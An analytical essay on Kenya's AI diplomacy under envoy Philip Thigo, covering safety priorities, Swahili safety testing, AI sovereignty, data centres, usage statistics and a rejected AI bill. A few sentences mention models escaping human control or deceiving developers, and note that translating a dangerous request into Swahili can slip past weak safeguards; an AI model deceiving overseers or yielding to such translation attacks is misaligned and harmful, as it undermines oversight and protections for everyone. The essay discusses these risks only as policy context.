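Thigo would probably answer this criticism as he answered Rutkowska in early 2025, when she asked what was missing from international talks on AI safety and security. He said "Inclusivity". In his view, talk of safety tends to be about geopolitics, while Kenya is more interested in what AI can do for development, so his team puts inclusivity and trust first. He described safety and security as values that make the technology resilient.

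When Rutkowska asked why others leave inclusivity out, Thigo answered, "let's be honest — it's political". He said anyone who raises inclusivity also has to raise the laws that keep some countries from getting the technology. He did not name a country, but the United States was restricting exports of AI chips at the time.

Thigo expects only a few countries to have large data centres. The others will have to send their data abroad to use them, so they need to trust whoever runs the machines. He also wanted algorithms to be explainable and free from manipulation, with a human involved in decisions. Many people would consider those demands part of safety, so he does not postpone all safety concerns.

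Someone worried mainly about frontier AI would still reverse the order, with good reason. If a model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, or escaped human control, it could harm people in countries that had no part in building it. Kenya should worry about this too, since it would have less money and fewer hospital beds than rich countries to respond with. Nobody can undo a catastrophe on that scale, whereas a country that misses out on AI for ten years may still catch up. Wider access could also add to the danger if capable models spread before anyone knows how to make them safe. Kenya holds the only African seat in the network, so if it puts these risks second, no other African government is there to press them.

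The case for Thigo's order is also strong. Exclusion is already happening, and it leads to deaths when people go without better diagnosis or flood warnings that AI could provide. Kenya has no frontier AI company to regulate, so it has more influence over whether AI works for Kenyans than over how a company in California trains its next model. Governments also have little reason to support safety rules that other countries wrote, especially if the rules limit their own access to technology, but any worldwide control of frontier AI would eventually need their cooperation.

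The two concerns overlap in the language tests. If a safeguard is weak in Swahili, anyone in the world can exploit that by translating a dangerous request into Swahili, so testing neglected languages protects everyone. But better language coverage would do little about a model that deceives its developers. Thigo's order of priorities seems reasonable as a choice about where Kenya can contribute most, but it is less convincing as a ranking of the risks. He did not tell Rutkowska which he meant.

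### Seats and evidence

Opoku, who founded an index of AI governance in Africa, thinks Kenya's approach is a model for the continent. He calls the network the primary mechanism for international coordination on AI safety science, and says African countries should pursue seats on such bodies instead of waiting for an invitation. He thinks coordination, rather than resources, separates Kenya from most of Africa.

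Most of Opoku's evidence consists of appointments, memberships, resolutions and awards. These show that Kenya has gained access, but he says little about what changed as a result. Nobody has measured the effects of Kenya's AI diplomacy the way researchers measured those of M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, so his own example has stronger evidence behind it. He points out that M-Pesa became famous partly because of this research, which included an estimate that the service lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty.

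Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, asks for more than representation. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Orembo bases the argument on a distinction between model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, and deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it and on whom. Model risks include deception and help with biological weapons, and Orembo calls concern about them legitimate. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers and a welfare system that gives people no way to appeal.

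A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm of this kind. Orembo cites the UN's Scientific Panel, which reported machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", a mistake that could kill a patient. Safety testers rarely find such errors because they rarely test in the languages concerned. Many safety measures also depend on strong institutions. A company's transparency report is much less useful where courts, regulators and journalists cannot act on it.

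Orembo concludes that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence about safety. Kenya's membership of the network is an encouraging first step, as is a scheme in which the country's communications regulator supervises new AI applications. But Kenya needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems independently. Since 54 countries cannot each build a sophisticated testing institute, Orembo proposes a regional one under the African Union.

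Opoku and Orembo both favour taking a seat in the network, since countries outside it lose a chance to shape the agenda and to test foreign systems. They differ on what Kenya still lacks, and the joint tests mostly support Orembo. Kenya supplied translation, annotation and ten tasks, while Singapore ran the models for the language, fraud and data-leak tests. In the separate cybersecurity part of the agent test, the UK, the EU and Australia ran the evaluations, and Kenya helped analyse the results. The contributor lists appear to include only four people from Kenya. Still, without the seat there would probably have been no Swahili results in either test, which supports Opoku.

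Safety institutes get early access to frontier models through voluntary deals with the companies, and a regional African institute might have little to bargain with. But it could study deployment risks without such deals by testing the products that African banks, clinics and governments already use. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched a standards centre meant to reduce dependence on outside assessments.

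### Thigo on risk in 2026

By August 2026 Thigo was describing AI's risks differently. In the radio interview carried by allAfrica, he put the loss of human agency first. That differs from the frontier concern that machines might escape human control, although both involve people giving up decisions.

Thigo said that "we're actually allowing technology to parent our kids". He wanted families to understand the technology well enough to take back decisions about parenting, and said the government was working towards a national conversation about safe use, without an emphasis on bans. He now described exclusion as a problem for people within Kenya who cannot keep up with the speed of change. He had mentioned exclusion first when speaking to Rutkowska and now mentioned it third, but he was speaking to Kenyans about their own use of AI, so the new order may reflect the audience more than a change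 of mind.

Child safety has since become the focus of Kenya's diplomacy on AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported on 17 September that Kenya was working with Australia, the UK and other countries on a declaration on AI safety. Thigo said the subject had gained momentum after President Ruto and President Macron of France discussed it at a summit in Nairobi.

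Five days later, Kenya signed a declaration with the company Anthropic. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) dates the signing to 22 September in New York, during the UN General Assembly. The agreement covers AI skills, research, safety and uses in the public sector, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the separate declaration between countries had an agreed text or had been signed.

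## AI sovereignty for Kenya and Africa

Testing gives Kenya some say over AI systems that other countries build, but Thigo also wants Africa to build its own. He made the case most fully in an article just before the Africa Forward summit, which Kenya and France hosted in Nairobi in May 2026. The Exchange, an African business site, quoted much of it. Thigo wrote that AI sovereignty is a "full-stack" problem because Africa needs control over seven layers: data, compute, energy, talent, models, uses and governance.

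He argued that sovereignty becomes "rhetorical" if even one layer of the stack is missing. If outsiders extract African data and no African institution governs it, the value goes abroad. Models that leave out African languages also leave out African life. Innovators who cannot afford compute cannot build, however skilled they are. If public institutions cannot use AI safely and well, the other layers will not improve public services.

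This is hard to reconcile with what he said on Tech Talk Africa two months earlier, when he called talent "the shortest path to sovereignty" and said that only a handful of African countries, including Kenya, had the energy for large-scale compute. If every country needed all seven layers at home, most of Africa could never be sovereign. The two statements are consistent only if a country can count layers that it shares or rents. He probably means this, since he also said that countries should invest in using compute even if they do not own it.

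A missing layer can therefore weaken a country without defeating it. Kenya did useful work on the Swahili safety tests, for example, even though Singapore ran the models. But Thigo's stricter claim fits big projects better. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power. According to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset*, the project is on hold because talks stalled over electricity and financing. Kenyan officials have acknowledged that the original plan needed more power than the country can spare for one data centre. Thigo often points out that 95% of Kenya's energy is green, but the country does not yet produce enough of it.

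### What the Africa Forward summit agreed

Thigo wanted France to agree to "a construction plan", not just a communiqué. Under his plan, France would help finance regional compute, cloud services under African control, and data centres that run on renewable energy. The two sides would also do research together, train each other's people and share data in ways that respect sovereignty. Africans would help set global technical standards.

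Thirty heads of state signed the summit's declaration, TechCabal reported. Its section on AI resembles Thigo's article and says that taking part in the AI age "requires investment across the full digital and AI stack". The leaders called for African ownership of data and AI systems, African language models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They committed to "mobilise public and private investment" in broadband, regional data centres, compute, clean energy and trusted data systems.

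This commitment, as TechCabal quotes it, includes no amount, deadline or specific project, so by Thigo's own standard it is a communiqué. The similar wording is weak evidence that he influenced it, although he was well placed to do so as the host country's envoy.

Other organisations made firmer financial commitments. In July 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, announced a $700 million programme to install AI infrastructure with Nvidia chips across Africa. In April 2026 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, committed $100 million to Raxio, which runs data centres in several African countries.

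### Shared compute, patient capital and cheaper models

In his 2025 interview with Rutkowska, Thigo explained that a data centre needs enough customers because it costs almost as much when its chips are idle as when they are busy. He said that Kenya had the clean energy, broadband and technology industry to support one, but "not sufficient workload". Neighbouring countries could make up the shortfall by running their work on Kenyan machines, but they would need common rules on moving data across borders and assurance that they kept control of their own data.

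The plan suits Kenya, which would be the host. A neighbouring country would depend less on an American company and more on Kenya, so it would need a good reason to trust Kenya more than the company.

Thigo also told Rutkowska that public-private partnerships do not work for AI. Governments and lenders designed them for roads and bridges, and many of the institutions that arrange the financing lack experience with technology. He said it is "just not possible" for a country with a GDP under $100 billion "to partner with a company worth $3 trillion."

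That comparison mixes two kinds of number, because a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect from it, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Annual figures still support his point. Center for Global Development's *AI at the EU–AU Summit* put big technology companies' planned AI spending for 2025 at over $320 billion, more than three times the yearly output of the economy Thigo described.

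Thigo proposes patient capital, meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return. He said big technology companies ran for years without profit, but investors do not give African companies the same time. He jokes that if today's technology giants had come from Africa, nobody would have funded them. On Tech Talk Africa, he criticised development banks for coming late to AI and called the African Development Bank's planned $10 billion AI fund "nothing" next to what OpenAI was raising.

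Somebody still has to bear the risk that a patient investment never pays off. If a government guarantees the investment and the data centre fails, the loss becomes public debt. Thigo warned Rutkowska that many countries need to invest without adding to their debt. He would like more of the money to be local. In August 2026 he called Kenya's reliance on outside investment "a risk", according to allAfrica.

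He also wants AI companies to charge poorer countries less for their models. His example was a dairy project that sends farmers advice through WhatsApp and, by his account, doubled their income in six months. The cost of models and compute makes it hard for small companies to expand such projects. Lower prices could also benefit the AI companies, since training a model costs the same however many people use it, and customers who pay less still add revenue. Each answer uses compute, though, so the price cannot fall to zero. Thigo also wants Africa to build its own models, and cheap foreign ones would make it harder for African developers to sell theirs.

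### Languages and oral cultures

In February 2026, Thigo made a cultural case for African AI models at a session in New Delhi on AI in local languages, where he shared a panel with David Lammy, the UK's deputy prime minister. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) transcribes the session. Thigo said that the Global South had always had intelligence, but not the power to decide how others recognise, record and transmit it. He argued that models without the Global South's languages put its civilisation at "almost existential" risk of extinction, because that civilisation is largely oral and keeps its values in language. He added that young Kenyans ask ChatGPT for emotional advice, and that he wants the answers to reflect their own cultures.

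"Extinction" is probably too strong. Languages die mainly when parents stop passing them on, and oral cultures survived centuries in which most books ignored them. But AI could speed up the loss if children have to use English to get help with school or a job. It could also help preserve oral knowledge, because machines can now transcribe speech at low cost, though they do it badly in many African languages. The Center for Global Development reports that speech recognition gets fewer than 5% of words wrong in English, compared with 30 to 50% in languages such as Swahili.

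Lammy announced support in New Delhi for AI in more than 40 African languages and for a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town, the first in Africa dedicated to public-sector AI. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a volunteer effort that began without funding in 2019, is working on 50 of the most widely spoken of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages and hopes to reach a billion people. If Thigo is right about the danger, most African languages will remain exposed to it even though these programmes will help most African speakers.

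### How many Kenyans use AI?

Thigo often cites heavy use of AI as one of Kenya's strengths. In March 2026 he told TelecomTV that about 46% of Kenyans had an internet connection. In August, allAfrica reported that Kenya ranked first for AI use among the countries in a DataReportal study, with 97.5% of respondents aged 16 and over saying they had used an AI tool in the previous month.

The ChatGPT figure covers only internet users, so it doesn't conflict with the figure for internet access. DataReportal took its data from GWI, a market research company that surveys people who are online.

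If the respondents are typical of everyone online, about 45% of all Kenyans used AI that month (0.46 × 0.975). That is close to an upper limit, because the survey covers only people aged 16 and over, and some of the 46% of Kenyans who are online must be younger. If, for illustration, a fifth of Kenya's internet users were under 16, the survey would be evidence of AI use by only about 36% of the population (0.46 × 0.8 × 0.975). People who answer online surveys are probably also keener on technology than other internet users.

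Microsoft's AI Economy Institute gave a far lower estimate, putting AI use in Kenya at 8.1% in January 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. This estimate is based on usage data, not interviews, and may miss some use on phones. The true share could be anywhere between the two estimates, but it cannot be close to 97.5%.

Thigo warned that the survey did not show that Kenya had the most AI users in the world, because the figure was relative to population. The figure is actually relative to the people GWI surveyed.

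### Skills and jobs

He also cautioned that using AI is not enough. In the August interview he said that Kenya needs skilled people who build things of economic value, and that good companies can fail to grow when the rest of the economy is not ready for them. His examples were Pezesha, which arranges loans for small businesses, and Twiga Foods, a food distributor. He wanted more local research, public contracts for Kenyan companies, and AI training within each profession.

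Thigo said "the reality is jobs will be lost", but he also forecast that the world would gain 170 million jobs by 2030 and lose 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. allAfrica attributes those numbers to the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. The Forum's projection covers other structural changes as well as technology, so the net gain is not a forecast of AI's effect alone. It is also a global total, and the new jobs could appear in different countries from the lost ones.

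Thigo told workers that anyone who does not combine their job with AI "will be displaced". The warning seems exaggerated for a country where, by his own figures, 85% of the economy is informal and more than half the people are offline. But it does explain why he worries about exclusion, since the people with the least access would have the least chance to adapt.

### Kenya's AI strategy

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is the government's plan for acting on many of these ideas. The OECD lists its three main pillars as digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. The South African law firm Michalsons also counts four supporting pillars: talent, governance, investment and ethics. Energy is the only layer of Thigo's stack with no obvious place among these seven pillars.

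Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, reported the launch on 27 March 2025. The Sh152 billion budget is about $1.18 billion over five years, or roughly $236 million a year. The whole plan therefore costs little more than the single data centre Microsoft and G42 proposed. A year after the launch, the government had still not fully resolved how to pay for it, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The budget is therefore better read as a cost estimate than as secured funding.

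According to the public record, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy led the strategy, though some press reports say that Thigo did. The ministry's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi* shows that the ministry launched the strategy with Kabogo as chief guest. Thigo's clearest contribution came afterwards, when he promoted the strategy abroad, looked for partners and helped choose projects. He may have shaped the text as an adviser to the president, but there is little public evidence that he did.

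Delivery has been slow. In January 2026, ten months after the launch, officials were still choosing projects. The national AI policy that was supposed to follow the strategy was still unfinished in December.

### The AI bill

Meanwhile, Parliament took up a proposed law that Thigo did not want. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Nyamu proposed a commissioner who could register and audit AI systems, an authority to set standards, and an advisory committee. Penalties would include fines of up to Sh5 million (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as harmful deepfakes.

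Thigo considered a binding law premature. He also argued on Tech Talk Africa that no single law could cover education, energy, tax and everything else AI affects. The government did not seem united on this. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law as part of the government's approach.

The Senate's technology committee rejected the AI bill in October because it thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, found the concern reasonable because many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups with thin margins, but pointed out that Kenya still has no dedicated AI law. The Data Protection Act of 2019 offers some protection against automated decisions. Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan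 Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had advised the Senate to wait for the national policy.

Thigo had argued for that order, though there is no public evidence that he persuaded the committee. The delay hurts people whom AI already harms, and Kenya has no date for the law that might protect them.

### African cooperation

Thigo has said that no country can build sovereign AI alone. In CIO Africa's *Why Africa Must Define Its Own AI future*, he called on African countries to pool data, compute and talent. The African Union's AI strategy takes a similar approach, focusing on building capacity, attracting investment and using AI in farming, health, education and climate work.

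The most ambitious plan came out of a summit in Kigali in April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Kenya and 51 other African countries as signatories, but not neighbouring Tanzania. The signatories promised regional data centres linked by a fast continental network, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and a $60 billion fund from public, private and philanthropic sources.

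Munga (2026), a former adviser to the Kenyan government, reports in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that the fund had yet to take off by late July 2026 and that only 5% of Africa's AI talent can get the compute they need. That is a problem for Thigo's view that talent is the shortest path. A country can train engineers without owning a data centre, but many of them will emigrate or do lesser work if they have no machines to use.

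The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is smaller and already exists. Italy and the UN Development Programme opened it in Rome in 2025 to help African companies find compute, partners and finance. Capital FM has reported that Italy committed Sh10 billion, roughly $78 million, to AI infrastructure in Africa. The money is useful, but European governments and companies will have a large say in how Africans use it.

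### Sovereignty and foreign partners

Kenya depends on outsiders at most layers of the AI stack. Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy* reports that the EU and Germany paid for the strategy's production. Thigo has sought access to tools and training from OpenAI. At Huawei's forum in Barcelona, he praised the company for its rugged, frugal equipment and for going where others had not. Whitehead's (2026) *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* notes that Kenya signed its cooperation agreement with Anthropic in September 2026, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats.

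Thigo sees no contradiction between AI sovereignty and using foreign technology. He told Rutkowska that sovereignty "should not be an excuse for isolationism" and compared it to embassies, which are sacred to the countries they represent but do not isolate them. On Tech Talk Africa, he said that Kenya would not choose between the United States and China and wanted the best technology available, which he thought mostly came from American companies. He added that negotiators have to understand compute, or they will get a bad deal and blame the company.

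His answer works where Kenya can change suppliers. Several companies sell network equipment and cloud services, and nobody can take back an open-weight model that a Kenyan company has downloaded. It works less well for advanced chips, which few companies make and governments can restrict. Thigo complained on the podcast that some companies refuse to sell to countries that have the money. Partners can also leave. Microsoft shut its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi in October 2026, as Ngugi's news site, Techweez, reported.

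### Whether to build data centres first

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, questions the emphasis on infrastructure, though it does not reject sovereign AI. It argues that large data centres need reliable power and will take years to build, and that governments could help people sooner through ordinary phones. In 2023, 63% of Africans had a mobile phone but only 37% used the internet. A text-message chatbot could reach many of the people who have phones but don't use the internet, without new infrastructure. A voice-call version could also help the roughly one-third of African adults who cannot read and write.

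The obstacle to using chatbots by text message is the price of the texts. A hundred exchanges cost about $0.09 in compute and $5.32 in message charges. Even if an AI company gave its model away, the total would fall by less than 2%, so Thigo's proposal for cheaper models would barely help people who use chatbots this way. Regulators would help them much more by getting phone companies to charge less for texts.

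Thigo accepts part of this argument. He favours small models that use little power and run on simple devices, and he does not want every country to buy its own compute. But a text service that relied on a foreign model would still leave Kenya importing its AI, and a voice service would work poorly in Swahili until somebody paid for better speech data. Cheaper texts and better Swahili speech recognition seem the sensible place to start, because both would help people who are offline now and neither depends on a data centre that Kenya cannot yet power.
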